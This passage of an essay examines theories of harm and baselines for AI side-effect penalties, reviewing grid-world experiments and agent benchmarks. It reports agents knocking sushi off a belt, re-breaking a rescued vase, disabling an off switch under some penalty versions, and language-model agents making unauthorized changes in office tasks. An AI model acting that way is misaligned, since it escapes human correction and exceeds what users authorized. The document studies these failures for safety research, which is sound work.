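The philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin hold that harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state, such as pain, injury or death, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. On this non-comparative account, the self-driving car that steers into the fence harms Bob because it injures him. We don't need to determine whether the alternative was a worse crash or a timely alert.

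The account also seems to solve the non-identity problem. Suppose a couple learn that a child conceived this month will have a painful condition, while a child conceived in the spring will not. They go ahead anyway, and their son has the condition but is glad to be alive. If they had waited, they would have had a different child, so he is no worse off than he would have been. Yet many people think the couple had a strong reason to wait. Gardner (2014) describes solutions on which an action can harm someone without leaving them worse off in any respect than they would otherwise have been, and notes that anyone who likes these solutions will be tempted by the non-comparative account. On this account, the boy's pain is bad in itself and his parents harmed him by causing it.

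Hanser has another argument for considering how badly off people are, not just how much they lose. Suppose you must lower the well-being of either a very well-off person or a much worse-off one by the same amount, and the loss would push the worse-off person below an important threshold. Hanser thinks the well-off person should bear the loss. Northcott replies that a good measure of well-being would already count the worse-off person's loss as larger, so the two losses are not equal. If Northcott is right, a designer can address Hanser's point by adjusting the well-being scale, while keeping the counterfactual comparison.

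The main objection is that people can suffer harm without ending up in a bad state. Suppose a woman wins $10 million in a lottery and a thief takes half. She is healthy, happy and still rich, but the thief surely harmed her. In a similar example from Hanser, an injury reduces a Nobel Prize winner's mental abilities from exceptional to very good. A defender who calls being $5 million short a bad state brings the baseline back, because the lottery winner is short only compared with what she had or would have had.

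The account can also imply harm where there is none, as with the patient whose operation partly cured blindness. Dim vision is a bad state, and the surgeon brought it about. To clear the surgeon, a defender has to say that the operation removed some of the blindness and didn't cause the dimness, but that claim again depends on how well the patient would have seen without the operation. Northcott attributes this problem to the word "harm", which is both a noun and a verb. The account describes the state a person ends up in, but harming someone also involves a change for the worse.

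A designer who adopted the account would need a list of bad states or a cutoff on the well-being scale. With a cutoff of 60, the pump patient whose score is 65 has suffered no harm, even if the pump lowered the score from 95. The account seems more useful as a minimum standard, such as a rule against causing death or serious injury, than as a complete definition of harm.

### Harm that depends on the conversation

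Alastair Norcross accepts that harm is comparative but denies that there is one correct comparison. He holds that an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than the "appropriate alternative" would have, and that the conversation helps determine which alternative that is. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, describes Norcross's example of a father's will. The father leaves Norcross half of the estate. Norcross would have inherited everything without a will, but he deserved nothing because he was an undutiful son. The claim that the will harmed him is true in a conversation about his plans to invest the whole estate, while the claim that it benefited him is true in a conversation about how he treated his father.

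Norcross reaches this view by looking for a counterexample to every fixed reading of "if the act had not been performed". In one case, Bobby Knight chokes someone he would otherwise have dismembered, which counts against comparing an act with whatever the agent would have done instead. Norcross uses another case against comparisons with inaction or absence. A scientist gives a visitor control of 100 buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If she presses nothing, a victim will suffer excruciating pain. Button 99 makes the pain slightly milder, and each lower button makes it slightly milder still, down to button 0, which prevents it entirely. She presses 99. The victim is a little better off than if she had done nothing or never come, but Norcross thinks it absurd to say that she benefited him.

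In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), Norcross adds a bystander who would have pressed button 0 but leaves on seeing the visitor at the controls. The visitor now harms the victim compared with her absence but benefits him compared with her inaction. This is the same difference as the earlier one between a hospital that never deploys an agent and one whose agent does nothing.

Eggleston defends the verdict that Norcross finds absurd, arguing that only a monster would press 99 but that the victim is still better off for it. Eggleston then reverses the case so that Vincent will enjoy extreme pleasure if Angela presses nothing, and each lower-numbered button gives him less. She presses 99. By Norcross's reasoning, she benefits him, because she could have pressed 0 and left him with no pleasure. But it seems more natural to say that she took a little pleasure away from him.

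Eggleston also objects that people could truthfully call an act harmful on Tuesday and truthfully deny it on Wednesday, without learning anything new about the act. Norcross replies that other words work this way. A politician who tells two audiences "my proposal is popular" may be right in one hall and wrong in the other. This is a fair reply about language, but it doesn't explain how a context selects its alternative. In *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, Sinnott-Armstrong raises this problem and suggests stating the contrast without claiming that any alternative is the appropriate one.

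Norcross considers two people discussing a rescuer who saved seven people from a burning building and could, at greater risk, have saved ten. They agree on all the facts but not on how many rescues anyone could reasonably expect. Norcross sees no more need to settle this than to settle who counts as tall. People in conversation can often leave such a disagreement unresolved, but the lawyers for the hospital and the family can't, because a court has to decide whether the hospital pays.

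The view gives little help with an agent's objective, which somebody writes before any conversation. It fits a language model better, since the model has a conversation to draw on. But a model that let the conversation fix its baseline would be easy to steer, because a user who wanted help with something damaging could keep bringing up a worse alternative until the request looked like a benefit.

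### Dropping the concept

Norcross says that harm has basically no role in fundamental moral thinking. Once we know how the victim fares under every button, calling one of the choices harmful adds nothing. Ben Bradley goes further and argues that moral theory should stop using the concept. De Villiers-Botha (2018) says in *Harm* that Bradley considers the counterfactual comparative account the most plausible one, but thinks that omissions and preemption defeat it. Bradley's own examples of these problems are Batman's failure to give Robin the golf clubs and the heart attack just before the cannonball.

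Three cases that Northcott discusses give some support to Bradley's pessimism. In one, a fielder catches a baseball that was heading toward the moon but would soon have fallen to the ground. In another, a hotel guest returns an unused drink coupon, and the receptionist, who has plenty of others, gives it to a new guest, whose free drink makes him ill. In the third, a loan shark breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before some hired thugs arrive to do the same. All three have the same structure, in which one thing does what another would have done anyway. Yet people deny that the fielder protected the astronauts on the moon or that the first guest harmed the second, while insisting that the loan shark harmed the shopkeeper.

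Northcott concludes that our judgments about preemption are unstable, and that it is too early to reject the counterfactual account because of them. Bradley could reply that if judgments vary this much between cases with the same structure, no definition will fit them all.

Johansson and Risberg argue in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* that harm is just a negative influence on well-being, and that recognizing this removes the grounds for Bradley's skepticism. They expect critics to call the analysis obvious or circular. It may still be true, but a programmer would need a way to tell whether an influence is negative, which the baseline was supposed to provide.

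Eggleston points out that much depends on the concept of harm, including tort law and the doctor's maxim "First, do no harm". A designer could drop the concept more easily than a court could, by telling the agent to maximize well-being and nothing else. The agent would then impose a loss on one person to give another a slightly larger gain.

### What a trial leaves open

Trials raise a different problem for counterfactual harm, because no patient is ever both treated and untreated. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out exactly how much this leaves open. Suppose a share *p* of patients survive without a drug and a share *q* survive with it. The share who die on the drug but would have lived without it is

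at least max(0, *p* − *q*) and at most min(*p*, 1 − *q*).

The lower limit holds because if fewer patients survive on the drug than without it, the drug must have killed at least the difference. The upper limit, which is the cautious estimate Richens and colleagues suggest, holds because the drug can only have killed patients who died with it and would have survived without it. In Kallus's example, a website's click rate is 50% with both the old version and a new one. The new version may have changed nobody's behavior, or it may have won over the half of users who wouldn't have clicked on the old one and put off the half who would have.

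Now take a drug that raises survival from 50% to 80%. Every row of this table fits that result.

| Survive either way | Saved by the drug | Killed by the drug | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 0% |

The top row is treatment 1 from the earlier example by Richens and colleagues, and the middle row is treatment 2. Enrolling more patients would not help tell them apart.

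Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range, because the limits apply within each group. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. On the drug, survival falls from 90% to 70% in one group and rises from 10% to 90% in the other. Overall survival still rises from 50% to 80%, but the drug must have killed at least 10% of all patients, and doctors now know which group should stop taking it.

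Even so, Kallus proves that the data determine the exact share only if, in every group, at least one of the two treatments gives all the patients the same outcome. This hardly ever happens. If each group gets whichever treatment works better for it on average, the data can never prove that this choice left anyone worse off than the other treatment would have, and they can rarely rule it out.

### Three options for tuberculosis

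Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, argue that the problem goes beyond missing data. In their invented example, doctors must choose among three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that may later turn into active disease. Strong antibiotics cause nausea, so half the patients don't take them properly and develop a highly resistant infection. Weak antibiotics have no side effects but seldom work. The table gives the share of patients with each outcome.

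| Outcome, from worst to best | Utility | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 4 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cured, with side effects | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cured, without side effects | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
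| **Expected utility** | | **3.5** | **3.5** | **3.5** |

Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, who end up better off than they could have been without treatment. The other half are better off only if they would have died untreated, which is true of at most a sixth of all patients. So compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest.

Weak antibiotics also benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of people when compared with strong ones. The half who would get the highly resistant infection on strong antibiotics are better off on weak ones, and so are up to a sixth who would be cured by either but would avoid the nausea on weak ones.

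Without treatment, however, 5/6 of patients would still have a latent infection, which is better than a resistant one. Weak antibiotics cure only 1/6, so at least 2/3 of patients, and perhaps 5/6, would be better off with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever the new option benefits at least as many patients as it harms will go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

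Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from work on trick dice, in which each die tends to beat the next in a circle. Better data wouldn't break the circle. Suppose we knew how every patient would do under every option, and the utilities were these:

| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
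| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers match the trial results. They also fit an assumption statisticians often make to narrow the range of possible harm, which is that healthier patients never do worse than sicker ones under any option. Yet strong antibiotics work better than no treatment for 2/3 of patients, weak antibiotics work better than strong ones for 2/3, and no treatment works better than weak antibiotics for 2/3.

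### What the circle depends on

The doctor goes in a circle because each option becomes the new baseline once the doctor adopts it. If no treatment remains the baseline throughout, the share of patients harmed is 0 for no treatment, between 1/3 and 1/2 for strong antibiotics, and between 2/3 and 5/6 for weak ones, so the ranking is consistent. But baselines do move in practice, since researchers usually test a new drug against the current standard treatment, and the baselines in some regulations have moved in a similar way.

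The circle also depends on counting patients and ignoring how much each one gains or loses, as Sawant and Stensrud themselves point out. In their example, saving a sixth of patients from death counts for no more than sparing a sixth of them some nausea.

A harm penalty like the one Richens and colleagues propose avoids the circle. With a fixed default, every option gets a single score, so the scores rank the options consistently. With a moving default, the agent switches only if the expected gain in utility is larger than the penalty. Because the penalty is never negative, every switch raises expected utility, so no series of switches can end where it began.

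The penalty has a different drawback, which is that it favors the default. In the version of the example where we know how every patient would do under each option, each option has an expected harm of 2/3 of a unit compared with either of the others. Since all three have an expected utility of 3.5, the default scores 3.5 and the other two score 3.5 − 2λ/3, where λ is the extra weight on harm. An agent with any λ above zero therefore keeps whichever option was already the default. Sawant and Stensrud get a similar result when they give harm more weight in the rule that counts patients. If a harm counts for more than twice as much as a benefit, the doctor never switches from no treatment. If it counts for one to two times as much, the trial results don't settle whether to switch.

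So the example is a strong objection to adopting treatments one after another by counting how many people do better, but a much weaker objection to a harm penalty if someone chooses the default carefully.

### Comparing averages

Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition based on average welfare, known as interventionist harm. A treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. This still involves a comparison, but only between the averages for two groups, which a randomized trial can measure. Nobody has to guess how the same patient would have done on the other treatment. Once someone has fixed the utilities, the ranking of treatments can't contain cycles.

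The ranking of treatments then depends on the utilities. With the numbers from 1 to 6 above, the three options tie. Suppose instead that death scores 0, the three infections score 3, 4 and 5 from worst to best, and the two cures score 9 and 10. Strong antibiotics then come first with 6, followed by weak ones with 5 and no treatment with about 4.2. If the infections score 1, 5 and 8 instead, no treatment comes first with about 6.7, followed by weak antibiotics with about 5.8 and strong ones with 5. The order of the outcomes is the same in both cases, but the ranking of treatments is reversed. Sawant and Stensrud say that any ranking of the three can result from some choice of utilities. Counting patients requires only the order of the outcomes, so it at least avoids this problem.

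The bigger problem is that average welfare doesn't distinguish between the two treatments with 80% survival. By that measure, neither is harmful compared with no treatment, even though treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it. A defender can reply that nobody knows in advance which patients those are, so a patient choosing between the two has an 80% chance of surviving either way. That reply is hard to fault as advice to one patient, but it will not satisfy the family of someone killed by an allergic reaction to treatment 2, or a designer who wants the agent to be more reluctant to kill a patient than to fail to save one.

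When the only outcomes are survival and death, and harm and benefit count equally, comparing averages and counting patients lead to the same choice. They can lead to different choices when harm gets extra weight, as it does under a harm penalty.

### Filling the gap with assumptions

Researchers who want to penalize harm to individuals have to supply the missing information themselves. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, openly assumes that the data include everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. It also assumes a correlation, ρ, between how well a person would do under one action and under another. Researchers can't determine ρ from the data, so they have to choose a value.

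In the version with normally distributed outcomes, the share of people harmed by an action is

Φ((*r*′ − *r*) / σ), with σ² = *s*² + *s*′² − 2ρ*ss*′.

Here *r* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the outcome under the action, *r*′ and *s*′ are those for a reference action, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. Suppose a treatment improves the average by 1 point, and both standard deviations are 1. The share harmed is 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5, and about 1% if ρ is 0.9, although the observed data are the same in all three cases.

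The method subtracts a penalty for this share from each recorded outcome and trains an agent on the adjusted data in the usual way. The test used the records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with one of four drug combinations as the reference. An agent trained without the penalty had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. With the penalty, the harm rate fell to 0.065–0.130, depending on ρ and the size of the penalty, and the average outcome fell to 4.90–5.70. The treatments in the records did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.383.

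These harm rates are estimates from the formula, because nobody can check which patients the drugs harmed. The reported rate for the agent without the penalty is 0.268 at every value of ρ, though the rate should change with ρ under the formula. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much the choice of ρ matters.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that an AI's behavior can reveal only a range for how much harm it expects from a decision, and the same gap explains why. The proof assumes that the AI maximizes expected utility according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people observe the AI. Even under these generous assumptions, an outsider can't narrow the range, because each end of it fits some internal model that would produce the same behavior. For example, an agent might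 give patients a drug because 80% survive with it and 50% without. It would do the same whether it believed that the drug killed nobody or one patient in five.

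## Ongoing processes: how agents behaved under each baseline

Most of the cases so far involve one decision, such as a dose or a swerve. An agent that runs a pump or drives a car makes thousands of decisions while the world around it keeps changing. A baseline that works well for judging single acts can give such an agent a reason to behave very strangely.

The first clear evidence of this comes from the experiments that Krakovna and colleagues ran at DeepMind for their 2018 paper on side effects, which they revised in 2019. They start from two simple tasks. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, even if walking through it is slightly quicker. A robot making an omelette has to break some eggs. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, but the penalty for distance from a baseline, described earlier, is more flexible. At each step the agent receives

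*r* − β × *d*(current state; baseline state),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* is the distance between the two states, and β sets how much that distance matters. With a suitable β, the shortcut isn't worth a broken vase, but the omelette is worth the eggs.

They tried the status quo, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines, each with three measures of distance:

- Unreachability is how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state.
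- Relative reachability is how much harder it has become, on average, to get to every possible state, compared with the baseline.
- Attainable utility is how much the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals has changed, compared with the baseline.

Suppose a room has two vases, each either intact or broken, which gives four possible states. Breaking one vase makes two states permanently unreachable, and breaking both makes three unreachable. Relative reachability gives penalties of 0.5 and 0.75. Unreachability gives a penalty of 1 in both cases because neither can be undone, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

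The worlds were grids of a few squares, and the agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. A score of 1 meant that the agent behaved as the designers wanted, and 0 meant that it did the unsafe thing the world was built to test for. The agent never saw this score. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300, kept the one that scored best, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The scores therefore overstate how well the penalties would work in the real world, where a designer couldn't use the hidden score to choose β.

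### The sushi and the vase

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry diner, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square. One route leaves the dish alone, and another of the same length knocks it off the belt. With the status quo baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent knocked the dish off and scored 0. To stay close to the baseline, the agent stopped a change it did not cause, which is called interference.

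At the start the sushi is uneaten, and the agent can still reach many states that contain it. Once the diner eats it, the agent can reach none of them, and the penalty counts this against the agent just as if it had destroyed the dish itself. Taking the dish away from the diner keeps those states available, so the agent has an incentive to do it. The two inaction baselines remove this incentive because the diner also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing. With these baselines, every penalty scored close to 1.

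Unreachability was an exception, because it produced no interference even with the status quo baseline. The agent could never return to the exact starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's choices. Krakovna called this an artifact of the grid world in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Both routes in the test also took the same number of steps, so interfering took no extra steps. The test therefore shows the direction of the incentive, but not how much an agent would give up to interfere.

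In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. With the inaction baseline and most of the penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. This is offsetting, which means undoing the effects of one's earlier actions to return to the baseline.

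If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so every step with an intact vase deviates from the baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent loses 1 point for each of these steps and rescues the vase on step 2. If it leaves the vase safe, it loses points for the other 18 steps and finishes with 32. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after five steps, it finishes with 45.

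The stepwise baseline avoided this with every measure. Once the vase is off the belt, the next comparison starts with the vase already safe, so the agent is penalized for the rescue once and gains nothing by reversing it. The status quo baseline also did well, because the vase was intact at the start.

Some versions of the penalty were exceptions here as well, because they measured only whether the agent could still reach a state, however long it took, and ignored any gain in options. They did not penalize the rescue, since the agent could always put the vase back, so there was nothing to offset. With one version of attainable utility, the agent sometimes avoided offsetting, probably because its learning had not converged.

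Another world had an off switch that would end the episode before the agent reached its goal, unless the agent disabled it. The table shows how agents behaved under the eight versions of the penalty in the vase and off-switch worlds, with the sushi result for comparison.

| World | Status quo | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the food under two of three measures | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
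| Vase | Keeps it safe | Puts it back in five of eight versions, and sometimes in a sixth | Keeps it safe |
| Off switch | Leaves it working | Disables it in three of eight versions | No result |

The three versions that disabled the switch penalize only lost options, so they do not penalize an agent for staying on, which leaves it with more options than being switched off. The versions that penalize both gains and losses left the switch alone, but those that used the inaction baseline all put the vase back on the belt. Penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making things better.

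In a fourth world, a box blocked the way, and the agent could push it into a corner, where it would be stuck, or take a slightly longer path that left it movable. The baseline made no difference here, since unreachability failed with all three baselines and the other two measures passed with all three. Across the four worlds, no version with the inaction baseline passed every test.

### Harm that arrives later

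In its simple form, the stepwise baseline fails to capture delayed harm, although it looked best in these results. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is still intact in mid-air. Every later comparison starts with the vase already falling, so it would break anyway, and the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating both courses forward. They take the state after the agent's action and the state after a no-op, and run each one on with the agent doing nothing. In the first simulation the vase breaks, and in the second it stays where it was. Each course gets a value of

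(1 − γ) × (*V*₀ + γ*V*₁ + γ²*V*₂ + …),

where *V*ₖ is how easily the agent could reach some state, or achieve some goal, after *k* steps of doing nothing. The number γ is a little below 1, so later steps count for less. The penalty then depends on the difference between the two values. An earlier method by Turner and others compared the two courses at only one later moment, which misses anything that happens after it.

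Simulating inaction forward creates a different problem when inaction is dangerous. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at almost any point leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it isn't penalized, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline that follows the road, which amounts to a default policy, but they admit that such a baseline is hard to define without tailoring it to the task.

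In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that measuring inaction from the agent's first step doesn't always help. If the agent takes over from a human driver on a highway, the car is already moving at that step, so doing nothing from then on leads to a crash too. They also object to simulating an agent that acts once and then freezes. A robot that jumps can't land properly in such a simulation, so it is penalized for a fall that wouldn't have happened. They suggest simulating what the agent plans to do next.

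### The open door

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that forward simulation doesn't solve. An agent opens the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house.

The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, because in the simulation the agent then does nothing and the door stays open. This penalty applies whether or not the agent later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Closing the door would change the default outcome, and Krakovna told AXRP that the stepwise baseline would penalize this. Under the inaction baseline, the agent never left the house and the vase is intact, so the agent has a good reason to shut the door behind it.

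Krakovna has also described a car that must speed up to reach its destination and will then hit a pedestrian at a red light unless it brakes. The stepwise baseline penalizes the car for the collision when it accelerates. Once the car reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so braking counts as a departure from the baseline.

Closing the door and braking are both offsetting, since each undoes an effect of something the agent did earlier. The stepwise baseline ignores everything before the latest action, so an agent that uses it has no reason to undo a rescue or reverse its own side effects. The inaction baseline gives an agent a reason to do both. Krakovna separates good offsetting from bad by asking whether the effect is part of the task. Saving the vase on the belt is the purpose of that task, while opening the door is only a means of getting to the store.

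The 2020 paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline, with a task reward that protects the effects people want. In the belt world, the agent got its 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and lost nothing by breaking it later. Suppose it instead gets 3 points for every step on which the vase is intact and loses 1 for every step on which the state differs from the baseline. Keeping the vase safe then earns a net 2 points a step, and breaking it earns nothing.

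Krakovna told AXRP that the earlier experiments had seemed to settle the matter in favor of the stepwise baseline, but that the vase world now looked like a less convincing test. In the first version of the vase world, the agent repeatedly put the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward each time. The researchers stopped this by making the vase move ahead of the agent, so that the agent could not catch up. Some of the evidence against the inaction baseline therefore reflects a badly designed reward rather than a flaw in the baseline.

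Lindner and colleagues give three reasons why a better reward may not be enough. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of keeping that work in place. Many tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes its task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

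Listing the effects that a reward should protect is also hard. AXRP host Daniel Filan gave the example of an AI that finds a cure for cancer. People then live longer and do many things they otherwise couldn't, and nobody wants the agent to undo any of it. Krakovna had no good answer, but suggested as a stopgap that the inaction baseline could restart from the current state whenever the agent finishes a task. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal model to find everything that follows from reaching the goal. The agent would be forbidden to offset those effects but could still offset others, so it could close the door but not break the vase on the belt. This approach needs a good causal model, though, and only works for tasks with a clear goal.

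The inaction baseline also becomes less relevant the longer an agent runs. After a year, the agent's actions are compared with a world where it has sat idle all year, which may have little to do with any choice it now faces. I think this is a serious problem for something like a hospital pump, which never finishes its task, so there is no obvious moment to reset the baseline.

### Keeping later tasks possible

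The main proposal in the 2020 paper is based on the idea that side effects matter because people will probably want something else done in the same place later. If the agent breaks a vase while crossing the room, nobody can ask it to put flowers in that vase tomorrow. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for being able to do an unknown later task. The paper treats every possible state of the world as the goal of one such task, and all the tasks as equally likely.

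On its own, this extra reward leads straight back to interference, because the agent can do more tasks involving sushi if it keeps the sushi away from the diner. The paper solves this with an imaginary second agent that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. Both agents then attempt the later task, and the real one gets credit only when both have finished. If the real agent would need *n* steps and the imaginary one *n*′, the credit is

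γ^max(*n*, *n*′).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the idle agent could put flowers in the vase in 5 steps. The real agent gets a credit of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if it can also do this in 5 steps. It gets the same credit if it can do it in 2, and none if it has broken the vase. For a task involving the sushi, *n*′ is infinite because the diner has eaten it, so the real agent gets no credit whatever it does and gains nothing by taking the dish.

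The paper also gives the first formal definition of an incentive to interfere. The incentive exists if any policy scores higher than the baseline policy when the reward for the task is set to zero. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method creates no such incentive in worlds without randomness, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

They tested it in the sushi and box worlds, a room with a vase on the shortest path, and a puzzle in which the agent collects two coins and can get two boxes stuck along the way. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

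| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase on the path | Box | Coins and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For later tasks, without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For later tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with the second reward failed in the coin puzzle because it could never return to the start after picking up a coin. From then on, jamming the boxes did not reduce its reward any further.

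These results come from an exact calculation, which ran out of memory on a puzzle with three coins and three boxes. A neural network that estimated the same reward could handle that puzzle, but protection against side effects was noticeably worse. The agent caused about one side effect per episode in that puzzle and about one every two episodes in the smaller one. With the estimated reward, the baseline still cut interference in the sushi world from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

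Randomness remains an unsolved problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will walk in and knock over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop them if they do, and it shouldn't break the vase itself if they don't. Comparing the outcome with an average of both possibilities can't ensure this, so the agent needs to know what would have happened this time. In a simulation, researchers can replay the same random numbers, much as the counterfactual formula for harm keeps the background noise the same. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could do this outside a simulation.

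### Small disturbances

In many real systems, a tiny change now leads to a completely different state later, so the actual course can diverge from the baseline even without chance events. Lindner and colleagues use the weather as an example. If walking across a room eventually changes where it rains, the world where the agent walked differs enormously from the world where it stood still, and almost every action gets a large penalty.

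If the penalty has a large weight, the agent does nothing at all. If the weight is small, the agent acts, but the penalty no longer prevents real damage because it doesn't distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather. This problem affects both inaction baselines. Better prediction makes the problem worse, since an agent that can foresee more consequences of walking across a room is penalized for more of them.

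Describing the world more coarsely, without the position of every raindrop, helps a little, but even a coarse description would include whether it rained. Lindner and colleagues take another idea from Armstrong and Levinstein, which is to compare probabilities. We would ask whether walking made rain more likely, rather than whether it rained after the agent walked and would not have rained otherwise. Almost no small disturbance makes rain more likely, so the penalty vanishes. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of this method.

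This approach conflicts with the one for the 10% visitor, which requires the particular course of events. An agent that compares only probabilities could not tell whether the visitor was going to break the vase that day. As far as I can tell, nobody has a baseline that handles both cases.

### Newer designs

Despite these objections, recent designs still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it because the inaction baseline can penalize a single action repeatedly. The paper's grid world is based on an old Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent has to reach a goal with vats in the way, and a person may be trapped in one of them.

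When the occupied vat was on the shortest path, an agent with no penalty freed the person 98.7% of the time, but only because it smashed the vat to get past. With a stepwise penalty for side effects, the rate fell to 0.3%. Like the robot lifeguard discussed earlier, the agent was not penalized for failing to help but would have been penalized for the damage. The researchers then added a reward for improving the trapped person's prospects, also measured against a no-op, and the rate rose to 99.8%. This supports the view that designers can add a duty to rescue to the reward without changing the baseline, though here they knew exactly which duty they wanted.

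*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) sets out a design for an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off. The agent has five aims in strict order of priority, and having a low impact is the fourth, just above the task. Because the agent can't see the whole state of the world, the impact penalty compares what it expects after its action with what it would expect after a no-op. The comparison covers only one step ahead, so the penalty would miss the falling vase unless one of the quantities it tracks is itself a forecast. The agent's first priority is to wait for a person's approval, which might catch some of what the penalty misses. The paper proves theorems and reports no experiments.

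Nayebi also asks whether the agent does people any good overall, compared with switching it off immediately. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same distinction between two uses of a baseline. Work on side effects uses a baseline to measure how much an agent has changed its environment, but the same design can sensibly use a different baseline to judge how well the agent has done.

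Other work addresses how to set the weight on the penalty. The usual advice is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to causing damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but adjusts the weight while the agent is running, with a guarantee on how often the agent breaks the rules. This helps with the size of the penalty, but the agent still needs a baseline to measure its impact against.

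### Agents that work on computers

Grid worlds are good at showing what an objective rewards because the agent learns close to the best possible behavior for its reward. If it takes the sushi, the objective is at fault. Krakovna also told AXRP that running the code catches mistakes people make when they only think a case through. But the worlds come with a predefined no-op, and the 2018 experiments used a perfect model of its consequences. The exact form of relative reachability also compares every pair of states, which is impossible in much larger environments. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that these measures require the agent to observe the state of the world, which an agent working on the open internet can't do.

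Tests of language-model agents have so far taken a different approach. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 frontier models 201 office tasks and checked whether they changed anything the user had not authorized. The models did so in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that achieved the goal. Unauthorized changes were most common when instructions were ambiguous, but they still occurred in an average of 8.4% of runs when the instructions were clear and the setup contained a trap.

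The standard in this test is the user's permission, which avoids some of the problems with using inaction as the baseline. If a user asks an agent to send an email, the sent email isn't a side effect, even though it wouldn't have been sent had the agent done nothing. However, somebody has to specify what the user has authorized for every task. The results show that unwanted side effects are common in capable agents. They don't show whether an impact penalty would make such agents interfere or offset, because the test doesn't vary the baseline in the agent's objective.

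Another limitation of the grid worlds is that agents could often avoid harm while giving up little or nothing. *HarvestBench* (2026) addresses this by testing whether language-model agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their instructions never mention.

The open-door case has a counterpart on computers, where an agent that has already done damage has to decide how much of it to undo. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what people want in this situation. In one of their cases, an agent posts a file of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel instead of a private one. A good repair is to delete the message, check who still has access, post the file in the right channel and tell the people concerned. That last step takes the world further from how it was before the mistake and from how it would have been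 if the agent had done nothing, so a penalty for distance from either baseline could discourage it.

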